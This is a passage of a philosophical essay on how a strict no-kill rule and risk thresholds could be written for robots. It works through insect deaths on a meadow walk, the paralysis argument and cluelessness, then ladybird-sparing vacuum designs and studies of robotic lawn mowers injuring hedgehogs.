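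Suppose a second skier, on another slope, is heading for another ten people. The threshold is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either skier considered alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both. Tarsney adds that the marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be odd for a rule to allow shooting both with two bullets but forbid it with one.

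Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk. It will still almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. A rule that adds up the risks would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society.

### A kilometre on foot

Robots that walk outdoors would face this problem all the time. Imagine one that crosses a kilometre of meadow in 1,500 steps. Each foot covers 0.02 square metres, and there are 10 insects per square metre. The robot avoids every insect it detects but misses 5% of them. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly small risks grow:

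- Insects where each foot would land: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2
- Insects the robot misses at each step: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or a risk of about 1%
- Expected deaths over the kilometre: 1,500 × 0.01 = 15
- Chance that nothing dies: 0.99^1,500, or about 3 in 10 million

Under a 5% threshold, the robot may take any one of these steps but not the whole walk. If it keeps a running total of the risk, the total passes 5% on its sixth step, about four metres from the start.

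The designer could accept the running total and have the robot stop when it reaches the limit. Huemer objects that what an agent may do would then depend on what it had done before. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty to convict again, while a new jury would need 95%. In the meadow, the owner could get round the limit with a relay of 300 robots. Each would take five steps, reach a total risk of 4.9% and hand over the parcel, and about 15 insects would die as before. The designer could prevent this by making all robots share one total, but then a robot might have to stand still because of steps another owner's robot had already taken.

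### Protecting each insect separately

As Tenenbaum (2017) explains in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold by asking who has a claim against the agent. Jane and Barry each have a claim not to be killed, but there is no combined person, Jane-and-Barry, with a further claim. The threshold should therefore apply to the risk each individual faces. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, so the marksman may shoot both. This also explains why a court system can be acceptable even though it is bound to convict some innocent people, since each innocent person runs only a small risk.

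In the meadow example, suppose the robot's feet could land anywhere on a strip one metre wide. The strip holds 10,000 insects and about 15 will die, so each faces a risk of about 0.15%. That is far below 5%, so the ban doesn't apply, and a worthwhile errand could justify the walk even though the robot's designer expects it to kill insects.

The rule would even let the robot walk without a camera. Its feet cover 30 of the strip's 1,000 square metres, so a blind robot would kill about 300 insects. Each insect's risk would be 3%, which is under the threshold. A designer could lower the threshold to 1% to rule this out, but the robot could then choose its route at random across a meadow 100 metres wide. It would still kill about 300 insects, but the meadow holds a million, so each would face a risk of only 0.03%.

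Huemer makes a similar objection with a soldier who could end a just war in several ways. Suppose the threshold is 10%. The soldier could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shot but allows the missile, because nobody in the cities faces more than a 10% risk. In the robot's case, the rule would keep it off a paved path where it had a 5.1% chance of crushing the only beetle, and send it through the meadow instead.

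Tenenbaum imagines someone who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but whose car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, but the trip is still plainly wrong. If the virus kills, a particular person dies, and the driver knew there would almost certainly be a victim. The same is true of the 15 insects. The errand's triviality could also explain why the trip is wrong, since even a permitted risk needs a good enough reason. But that explanation weighs benefits against deaths and doesn't rely on the absolute ban.

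Risks to one individual also add up. The total risk to an insect that stayed on the strip would pass 5% on the robot's 35th walk. A robot making one walk a day would have to stop after five weeks if the insects lived that long, but could continue indefinitely if they lived only a few days, as adult mayflies do.

### Judging each choice by itself

Tarsney tries to give the threshold a non-arbitrary basis using stochastic dominance, a way of comparing gambles. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Choosing the second ticket seems hard to justify.

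His main example is a possible promise, but the reasoning carries over to the robot. Suppose that killing an insect is the worst possible result and sparing one that was in the way is the best. If no insect is there, stepping ahead is worth 20 and going round is worth 5:

| | Insect in the way (probability *p*) | No insect (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Step ahead | Worst result | 20 |
| Go round | Best result | 5 |

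Going round has a probability *p* of achieving 20 or better, and stepping ahead has a probability 1 − *p* of doing so. Going round therefore dominates when *p* is at least 0.5, so the robot must not take a step that has at least a 50% chance of killing.

A limit of 50% is extremely lax. Tarsney admits that a judge should worry about punishing the innocent even at a 49% chance. He offers the result as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. The result also depends on counting a spared insect as a duty fulfilled. If sparing one is merely not wrong, and is worth the same 5 as any other detour, then stepping ahead keeps some chance of the 20 unless it is certain to kill. Dominance would then rule out only certain killing, and Huemer rejected that limit because it hardly ever applies.

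To deal with the adding-up problem, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and not rating the risk of a series as a whole. The walk then consists of 1,500 permitted choices. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices, because the marksman could have spared either of them. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he faces a single choice, and a 5% threshold forbids shooting because the risk is 7.8%. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive. It would also be strange for a robot that decided on each step as it came to be allowed across the meadow when one that had to commit to the whole route at the start was not, even if both would take exactly the same steps.

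Tarsney argues through a series of cases that absolutists have to accept something of this kind. In the first, a person runs a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems permissible for a thousand people to do the same, or for one person to do it a thousand times in her life, or a thousand times at once by pressing a single button. In the last case, the button is certain to kill exactly ten people while saving 10,000, and she knows the names of the ten. Each case closely resembles the one before, but an absolutist must forbid the last. He thinks the least implausible place to stop is between making a thousand separate choices and making a single one.

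### When the walk is an act of its own

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible, and considers this an advantage of his view. He thinks moral rules apply to kinds of act, such as killing someone, endangering someone or imposing a trivial risk. Risk matters because it can change what kind of act someone is performing. A series of acts, or a policy, can also be an act in its own right.

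In one of his examples, an office worker brings his dog to work although an unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. She would fall ill only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog, which is very unlikely on any one ride. Then the worker becomes the building's lift operator and rides up and down all day with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but over so many rides he exposes her to a significant risk. If she fell ill, he could no longer call it a tragic coincidence.

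In the same way, a robot imposes a trivial risk by taking one step across the corner of a lawn but kills insects by crossing a kilometre of meadow. Tenenbaum adds that when an act is pointless unless the agent repeats it, a ban on the series can extend to each act in it. One step towards a house a kilometre away achieves nothing, so the robot shouldn't take even that step. This suits a strict no-kill rule better than judging each step alone, because a designer who has done the arithmetic knows that the whole walk will kill. But a programmer needs an exact number, and the boundaries between Tenenbaum's kinds of act are vague. The lift operator may bring his dog on rare occasions, for example, but nobody can say exactly how many.

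### Doing without a threshold

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects a threshold for killing under uncertainty and argues for adapting decision theory to fit moral rules. In *Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017), he argues that killing someone is a graver wrong when the risk of killing them was higher. In his example, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building has been silent and the chance that it is occupied is 1%. In another, she can hear a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing is worse because it leaves Bruce's survival more to luck and shows less respect for him. By going ahead, Allie treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition when the risk is 80%, and at most 100 times the profit when it is 1%.

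By the same calculation, a designer whose robot takes a step with a 1% risk of killing an insect has treated the insect's life as worth no more than 100 times what the step achieves. Designers may find this a useful check, but it gives the insect's life a finite value, which a strict rule does not allow. Lazar is concerned with people, and he mentions the insects in the building only to show how little Allie cares about Bruce when she knows he is inside.

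Huemer also recommends giving killing a finite weight. If killing an insect for certain has weight *W*, then a chance *p* of killing one has weight *pW*. The adding-up problem disappears, because 1,500 steps at 0.01*W* each come to 15*W*, the weight of the 15 expected deaths. But killing any number of insects would then be justified if the parcel were valuable enough.

Other philosophers change the calculation but keep the absolute, or lexical, priority, which means that no amount of the lower-ranked consideration can outweigh the higher-ranked one. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed scoring outcomes separately for deaths and for lesser goods, and using the lesser goods only to break ties. Since even a tiny difference in the risk of death would prevent a tie, he also proposed ignoring risks below some very low limit.

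In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith builds on this proposal and shows how easily someone could get round the limit. Suppose the limit is one in five million, and a pile of ten million pills includes ten poisoned ones. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so someone who lists the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes could ignore them all. A robot could do the same by dividing its footprint into small enough squares and ignoring the risk in each.

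Smith would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. Suppose someone spends an hour without protection in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second is tiny, but an infection in that second would need no special explanation, so the visitor can't ignore the risk. Similarly, if a robot fails to detect 5% of insects, finding one under its foot would need no special explanation, so the robot can't ignore that risk, however small the patches it divides the ground into. On a freshly swept floor indoors, a crushed beetle would need explaining, so the robot could proceed.

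Smith offers this as a way to model lexical priority and doesn't argue that anything has it. For a no-kill rule, his measure usefully distinguishes deaths caused by the robot's normal operation from freak accidents. Its weakness is that it doesn't consider the number of robots. On his account, an accident somewhere in a fleet is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal accident that could happen to one of its robots. A company could therefore ignore freak accidents even if its fleet was so large that one happened every week.

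### What the designer has to choose

A designer who uses a threshold must decide what it applies to. This is what a 5% threshold would mean in the meadow, with a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make the walk once a day for a year:

| Threshold applies to | Risk | Does it permit the walk? | What the designer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 1% | Yes | Up to about 75 deaths per kilometre |
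| Each trip | Almost 100% | No | The robot stays at home unless it misses fewer than one insect in about 5,800 |
| Each victim | 0.15% | Yes | Any number of deaths, if enough insects share the risk |
| The whole fleet | Almost 100% | No | The robots stay at home unless they miss fewer than one insect in about two billion |

A threshold per step is the easiest to program, because the robot needs to consider only where its foot will land next. But the size of the foot then matters more than it should. A robot with many small feet could stay below the threshold while a robot with two large feet exceeded it, even if both killed the same number of insects.

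If the threshold applies to each trip, the designer has to define when a trip ends, or an owner could split one delivery into 300 short ones. A threshold per victim requires an estimate of how long the insects live and stay on the robot's route, and it allows more deaths in a crowded meadow. With twice as many insects on the strip, about 30 would die instead of 15, but each would still face a risk of only 0.15%. If the threshold covers the fleet, every new robot the company sells reduces the risk that the others may take. Two companies with 500 robots each would together be allowed twice as much risk as one company with 1,000.

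Someone who holds a strict rule has good reason to reject the thresholds per step and per victim, because both permit a walk that the designer expects to kill 15 insects. The threshold per trip is hard to meet, but a robot could meet it by changing where it walks. With the same camera, it could walk the kilometre within that threshold if the ground had fewer than about one insect per 30 square metres, which is more likely on a swept pavement than in a meadow.

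## Whether remote and indirect deaths count

A robot that keeps to a swept pavement may crush nothing and still change who dies later. Suppose it delays a cyclist by two seconds. She reaches the next junction late, a driver brakes for her, and everyone behind him gets home slightly later. If one of them conceives a child that night, a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different person is born. If that person ever kills someone, the robot's delay was part of the cause. Whoever writes a strict no-kill rule has to decide whether the robot broke it.

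### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd, and they use it to cast doubt on the views that lead to it. Their main example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary actions have vast indirect effects. The drive slightly delays other people, and a few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. Everything the resulting person does, and everything that person's descendants do, then follows partly from the drive.
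2. These effects include many deaths and many rescues. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in every thousand are fatal. Some people will therefore die in crashes because of the drive, and others will escape crashes because of it.
3. Doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the harm someone does counts for more than an equal benefit.
4. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing it. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine or let somebody else save five with it, you should hand it over.
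5. The driver has no reason to expect more remote deaths if she goes out than if she sits still at home. But if she goes out she does the harm, and if she sits still she only allows it.
6. She should therefore sit still.

A single drive may not change who is conceived. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably changed a conception once it has affected about 700,000 days of people's lives. Their argument requires only a significant risk, though, and a small change to someone's day tends to affect the days that follow.

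MacAskill and Mogensen support the third step with a thought experiment about a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. Most people who believe in a constraint on doing harm would refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to buy milk is much the same gamble.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose 1,000 remote deaths and 1,000 remote rescues will follow whether the driver goes out or stays in, but her choice affects who dies and who is rescued. Suppose also that a death she causes counts as −2, a death she allows as −1, and a life saved as +1 either way.

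| | Deaths | Lives saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | −2,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Sit still | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

No carton of milk is worth 1,000 on this scale. Extra benefits wouldn't help either, even if the good in people's lives vastly outweighs the harm, as *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a later critique, suggests it may. If each option led to 5,000 rescues, both totals would rise by 4,000 and the gap would stay the same.

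The argument depends on counting a remote death that the driver causes as −2. If such deaths counted as −1, the options would tie and the milk would be the deciding factor. Believers in the constraint already accept the −2 for someone who runs over a pedestrian, but they can dispute whether a death several generations later is also something the driver does.

They can also dispute whether sitting still is merely allowing harm. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, and lying there seems very close to killing her. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that such cases are unusual, and that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it probably requires something almost as bad, such as never planning anything. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, doubts that the objection would help much anyway. If every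 option counts as doing harm, the agent presumably has to find the least harmful one, which could take over her life.

A strict no-kill rule makes the problem worse, because a single remote killing would forbid the drive, whatever good came of it. MacAskill and Mogensen mention *sallekhana*, the Jain practice of fasting to death, as a precedent and describe it as a final act of passivity that harms no living being.

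### Cluelessness

People who judge actions only by their outcomes escape this argument, since they count a death the same whether the agent caused it or allowed it. They have a different problem, which James Lenman raised in 2000. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he argues that actions that affect who exists normally have massive consequences that nobody can trace, and that many trivial actions lead to such actions. We can therefore foresee only a tiny fraction of what our actions cause. If rightness depends on all the consequences, we seem to have no idea which actions are right.

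In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The effects don't fade with time, because each conception this changes leads to further effects. The gap between the good and bad effects also tends to grow as their number increases, so they can't be expected to cancel out. If an action has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the average gap is proportional to √*n*. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 times the size of a single effect, which could easily far exceed the benefit to the old lady.

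Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects do cancel out in the agent's expectations. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and neither is more plausible. If the agent gives the two possibilities equal probabilities, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the agent can decide by the effects that can be foreseen.

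Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, the principle that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities we have no evidence to choose between. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red seems to be ½, because it is either red or not, but also 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible colours. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle fails, but points out that we rely on some version of it whenever we treat an unfamiliar coin as equally likely to land heads or tails. Nobody has worked out exactly which version is right. Her defence depends on the old lady being a clear case for applying the principle, which seems reasonable.

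Greaves calls cases like this one simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect one choice to have better unknown effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetric, a donor has no grounds for assuming they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which makes cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

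A garden robot would face both simple and complex cases. Choosing whether to go left or right around a flower bed is a simple case as far as next year's insects are concerned. Lifting a toad out of a drain is a complex one, because the toad will eat beetles for years, but many of those beetles would have hunted other insects.

Greaves's answer to simple cases doesn't help the driver who believes in a constraint on doing harm, because the paralysis argument already assumes that the expected deaths are equal whether or not she drives, and it still implies that she should stay at home.

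### Other people's choices

Many of the deaths that follow from the drive also depend on somebody else's decision. If Bob exists because of the drive and grows up to murder someone, we blame Bob. Warren Quinn suggested that the constraint on doing harm should exclude harms that are remote from our actions and result more directly from another person's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator will then buy them from a competitor. This shows that someone else's later choice doesn't always excuse the person who acted earlier. But it might still excuse the woman buying milk, who, unlike the trader, isn't knowingly supplying a murderer.

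*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* offers a closer comparison, in which you cut in front of a driver called Eric on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes differently, but you haven't harmed its victims. The essay concludes that changing how an event happens need not count as harming anyone if an event of the same kind would have happened anyway. That fits the supermarket drive, since the delayed stranger would have had some child or other. It is less convincing if you know the delay will bring a particular clerk back from lunch in time for Eric to shoot her. The excuse seems to depend on what you know as well as on Eric's choice.

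Even if the robot were excused from every death that depends on another person's choice, it still could not act. Road accidents also involve ice and falling branches, which are nobody's choice. In a garden, the robot might delay a ladybird for a second, so that it lays its eggs on a different leaf and its larvae eat different aphids. Frost, birds and toads cause most of the later deaths, and none of them can be held responsible in the robot's place.

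### Deaths nobody could foresee

Lenman says that if consequences are too remote to foresee, the agent should "ordinarily simply not regard them as of moral concern". MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" means. If it means certain to happen, the agent is allowed to take reckless risks. If it means above some fixed probability, the agent may ignore any risk below that limit, however bad the result. Suppose you are about to press a button that gives you a modest benefit and has a chance just below the limit of killing one person. You then learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You clearly need to think again, so how much risk you may ignore depends on how bad the result would be.

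Unruh notes that "foresee" is ambiguous. The driver can foresee that somebody will die without foreseeing who, when or how, and that can be enough to make an act wrong. In Unruh's example, it would be wrong to spill a chemical into a well knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue, even if the victims are not yet born.

The well example also counts against protecting only identifiable individuals, since nobody can name the people who will drink from the well. Another problem is that, under a no-kill rule with this restriction, the robot would not be responsible for any beetle it had failed to notice.

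A long and tangled causal chain does not excuse the agent either. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a conjuror's box containing a machine with millions of parts that nobody understands. Pressing its button will kill the person in the middle of the front row, and whoever presses it has killed that person, however complicated the mechanism.

### When nobody's prospects get worse

The chemical in the well makes things worse for whoever drinks from it, whereas the drive to the supermarket is, as far as anyone can tell, as likely to save any given future person as to kill them. Perhaps an act is acceptable if, judged beforehand, it leaves nobody worse off.

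MacAskill and Mogensen test this with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would cost more lives among the patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying it would raise everyone's chance of survival. Most people still think the town shouldn't buy it.

Unruh replies by counting each kind of harm separately. The ambulance lowers everyone's overall risk of dying but raises their risk of being run over, so the constraint still applies. She contrasts this with Ann, who finds a rock balanced on the rail of a motorway bridge and swaps it for an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and onto a different car. If it kills a driver, Ann has caused that death. But she didn't raise any driver's risk, so what she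 did is far less bad than placing a rock on an empty rail.

In another of Unruh's cases, a health officer is running an emergency vaccination in which some vials carry the disease. A second store has the same proportion of bad vials but requires less paperwork. Switching stores will almost certainly change who falls ill, but it seems permissible because nobody's risk increases. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) defends the general principle that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this principle, the −2 in the table becomes −1, and the driver is permitted to go and get her milk.

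This is the best reply because it explains why the well is different without appealing to distance. It also keeps ordinary constraints on risk. A robot that crosses a meadow raises the risk to every insect on its route, so Unruh's principle would not excuse the walk.

Unruh needs a principled limit on how finely to divide harms. She has to treat deaths caused by an ambulance as a separate kind of harm from the deaths it prevents. But someone could describe the supermarket drive just as finely, as raising the risk of being killed by a person who exists only because of that drive.

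The principle can also permit more when the agent knows less. If Ann learned that the new rock would fall on Dave's car, she would have to leave the old one alone. A reader commenting on the essay about Eric raises a similar worry about agents who avoid learning whom they will harm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, similarly objects that views based on people's prospects give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity. A duty to gather evidence would remove some of the temptation to stay ignorant.

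Finally, Unruh's answer works only when the unknown effects are balanced, as in Greaves's simple cases, so it doesn't settle what the robot should do about the toad.

A no-kill rule forbids killing a beetle even if the beetle owes its existence to the robot. But if the rule instead forbids making others worse off, some would say that most remote victims don't count, because they would never have existed without the act and so can't be worse off for it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the people an act brings into existence go on to harm others who would have existed anyway, and that this continues for hundreds or thousands of years. In a garden, victims who would have existed anyway would run out far sooner, because insects have much shorter generations.

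### Intention and salience

Richard Chappell, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), credits David O'Brien with a simpler way to avoid paralysis. The driver doesn't intend any of the remote deaths or use them as a means of getting milk. If the constraint covers only harms that people intend or use as a means, as the doctrine of double effect suggests, it doesn't forbid the drive because of those deaths.

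Chappell expects most believers in constraints to want more than this. They also think it wrong to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five, even though the death is only a side effect. He adds that Howard Nye, who published a very similar argument in 2014, argues against using double effect here.

Chappell's more troubling suggestion is that our intuitions follow salience. A victim we can see or touch seems to matter far more than an unknown victim centuries away, which would explain why the paralysis argument seems absurd. But salience is a poor reason for counting one death more than another, so if nothing else separates near deaths from remote ones, the constraint on near deaths is hard to justify too. Unruh's rock example at least partly answers this. Ann's two possible victims are equally visible, and the difference between her two acts is whether she raised the risk.

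A commenter on Chappell's post proposed giving a harm less weight the more steps separate it from the act. Chappell answered that this would discount a death in the conjuror's box far too much.

### Working for the far future

MacAskill and Mogensen favour another response. On their view, getting the milk is not justified because its benefit is small and immediate, while the remote harms are enormous. Someone working to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity has an enormous remote benefit to weigh against those harms. According to Southan's *Summary*, this response requires that a large enough surplus of benefit can justify the harm, and that tireless work for the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce such a surplus.

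MacAskill and Mogensen write that "to escape paralysis, your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They accept that this is extremely demanding, but point out that consequentialism demands much the same.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that the escape fails on its own terms, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a future of astronomical suffering more likely, and harms are supposed to count for more than benefits. The objection is strong against work that only prolongs the future, but weaker against work that improves it, such as reducing the risk of that suffering. Such work would still need a very large expected surplus of benefit over harm.

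A robot under a strict no-kill rule can't use this escape, so it could not cross the road even to deliver a vaccine.

### What a no-kill rule has to say

If the rule is to permit any movement, it can't count every death that the robot's movements help to cause. Four garden cases show which deaths different restrictions would exclude. In the first, the robot lifts a stone and the sun kills the ant larvae underneath. In the second, it moves a stone that a gardener had put beside a nest as a warning, and she treads on the nest. In the third, it crushes a beetle that a mower was about to crush. In the fourth, it delays a ladybird, and the delay changes which insects live and die in later years.

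| The rule counts only deaths that | Larvae | Nest | Beetle | Later insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot causes by contact | No | No | Yes | No |
| don't pass through a person's choice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| the robot intends | No | No | No | No |
| the robot makes more likely, on the evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The answer in the last column has to be "no", or the robot can never move. Exempting other people's choices is therefore not enough. Counting only deaths caused by contact would let the robot poison a pond, and counting only intended deaths would let it drive over anything in its way. The fourth restriction works best, but it excuses crushing the beetle because the mower would have killed it anyway, which few people who hold a strict rule would accept.

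Combining the first and fourth restrictions would mean that an act breaks the rule if it kills an animal by contact, or if it makes an animal's death more likely on the evidence the robot had or should have gathered. The animal need not be identifiable or even alive yet, so using a poison that lingers until next spring's insects hatch would count. The rule would still need a threshold for ignoring tiny increases in risk, and a baseline for measuring those increases.

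This formula does not count the insects that die later. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the distinction between doing and allowing isn't important, in the right way, to the potential victims. One could say the same of causal distance, since an aphid dies whether the cause is the ladybird's delay or a wheel. A defender of the formula can answer that the robot had no evidence that moving differently, or staying still, would have led to fewer deaths, so a rule that counted the aphid could not have guided it.

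Which deaths count would also change as people learned more. If researchers found that a robot's headlamp kept moths from breeding and that the bats that feed on them starved as a result, the bats' deaths would no longer be too remote to count, and the makers would have to change the lamp.

The toad in the drain is still an awkward case for the combined rule. Lifting the toad out makes the deaths of some beetles more likely, so the robot must leave it there. Exempting deaths caused by other animals would allow the rescue, but it would also allow the robot to open a henhouse door for a fox.

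## Which victims a machine can detect

A robot that decides how to move based on the evidence it has gathered can protect only the animals that show up in that evidence. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner gathers very little, and it sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that would spare ladybirds. Bendel points out that many people like ladybirds, which crawl too slowly to get out of the way.

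### A vacuum cleaner for people who like ladybirds

The design combines three tests. A colour sensor responds to red, reddish or yellowish objects. Pattern-recognition software measures the size and spacing of any spots. Image recognition then tries to identify the whole animal. Bendel wants all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, and the robot should clean that up.

A designer still has to decide what happens when the tests disagree. Suppose each test recognises 90% of ladybirds and wrongly reacts to 5% of crumbs, and the tests make their mistakes independently. These figures are invented, but they show the choice:

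| The robot stops if | Ladybirds spared | Needless stops per 10,000 crumbs |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests are positive | 72.9% | About 1 |
| At least two are positive | 97.2% | About 73 |
| Any one is positive | 99.9% | About 1,426 |

An owner who mainly wants a clean floor would choose the first row, and the robot would kill more than a quarter of the ladybirds it met. Someone who holds a strict no-kill rule would choose the last row and accept a robot that stops for one crumb in seven. Real tests would do worse because their mistakes are not independent. Poor light under a sofa, for example, affects all three.

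Bendel sets out the robot's choices as a decision tree. The robot checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. The robot could suck in a ladybird but not a cat, so it stops for the ladybird and, if anyone is home, tells the owner. It could also try to scare the animal away. Bendel considers having the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release, which would let it carry on cleaning but might injure the insects. Numbered notes give the moral, economic or safety reasons for each branch, and the maker could print them in the manual.

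The tree makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people vacuum specifically to remove them. Bendel admits that this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly machine, but argues that a household robot doesn't need a morality that everyone shares. In his view, the robot does what its owner would have done, and buyers can choose between models with different exceptions, much as they choose fair-trade or organic food.

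This lets someone build the robot before philosophers agree about spiders. But people buy fair-trade coffee for the growers' sake, and if a spider has a claim not to be killed, a robot owner's dislike of spiders doesn't remove that claim. The argument also gives owners with strict principles less freedom than it seems to. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) defends the Partnership Principle, under which people may use an autonomous robot for a task only if they reasonably believe that it won't violate their own obligations. A Jain householder could therefore buy only a model that spares spiders too. The paper allows that the principle may not apply where a robot can't do significant harm, as when a Roomba bumps into someone's toe, but a Roomba can seriously harm a spider by sucking it up.

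Students built a LADYBIRD prototype in a project Bendel started in 2017. In 2019 and 2020 a team he led built another prototype, a robot mower called HAPPY HEDGEHOG. It uses a thermal sensor to find warm objects in the grass and image recognition to check whether they are hedgehogs, and it stops mowing if they are. Detecting heat is useful at night, when hedgehogs are active and an ordinary camera picks up little. It is far less useful for finding toads and beetles, whose bodies are usually about as warm as the ground.

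### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

The mowers people could actually buy did much worse. In 2020 Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. Each model made 12 runs, one for each combination of four sizes of hedgehog and three positions. The hedgehog lay on its side with its back to the mower, lay with its belly to the mower, or stood facing it. The mower usually started three metres away, so that its blades were at full speed when it arrived. The team sorted the results into six categories:

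| Category | What the mower did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Turned away without touching the hedgehog |
| 1 | Nudged it and turned away |
| 2 | Flipped or partly lifted it and turned away |
| 3 | Drove onto it without breaking the skin |
| 4 | Injured it with the blades |
| A | Drove over a juvenile, which passed under the blades unmarked |

No run ended in category 0. Even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera had to touch a hedgehog before they reacted to it. None detected a juvenile under 200 grams. Most of these small hedgehogs passed safely beneath the blades, but the team had set the mowers to their highest cutting position to keep the grass intact. The result might be different at a lower setting.

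With larger hedgehogs, the damage varied widely between models. Excluding category A runs, the Gardena Sileno Life did no damage in 10 runs, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 injured the hedgehog in 8 out of 9. The injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs and a partial decapitation.

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models, including several from the first round. They used hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 grams in six positions, so they did not retest the smallest juveniles. This time one mower turned away before contact, but it drove onto the hedgehog when the team repeated the run. They suspect that the first time it had detected something bigger in the background, such as their camera.

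### Do the blades make a difference?

After the first round, the team concluded that three features made mowers safer. Pivoting blades fold into a protective frame when they hit anything harder than grass, whereas fixed blades stay exposed. A skid plate shields the blades from below. Front-wheel drive also seemed to help. These are the shares of runs that ended in injury:

| Feature | Mowers with it | Mowers without it |
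|---|---|---|
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) | 44 of 151 (29%) |

After the second round, they found no clear effect of any feature. The two conclusions differ largely because the statistical methods differed. The first analysis used chi-square tests, which treat the 180 runs as independent, but ten runs by one mower are mostly evidence about that mower. Only four models had skid plates, and all four were Husqvarnas, so the benefit could have come from anything else those machines shared. Only three models had front-wheel drive, and every model with either feature also had pivoting blades.

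The second analysis used a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·*x* + *u*ₘ

Here *p* is the probability that a run causes injury, and *x* is 1 if the mower has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* measures the feature's effect, and *u*ₘ adjusts for everything else that makes model *m* more or less dangerous. With this adjustment, a feature counts as having an effect only if it makes a difference across many models. The team also accounted for the hedgehog's height.

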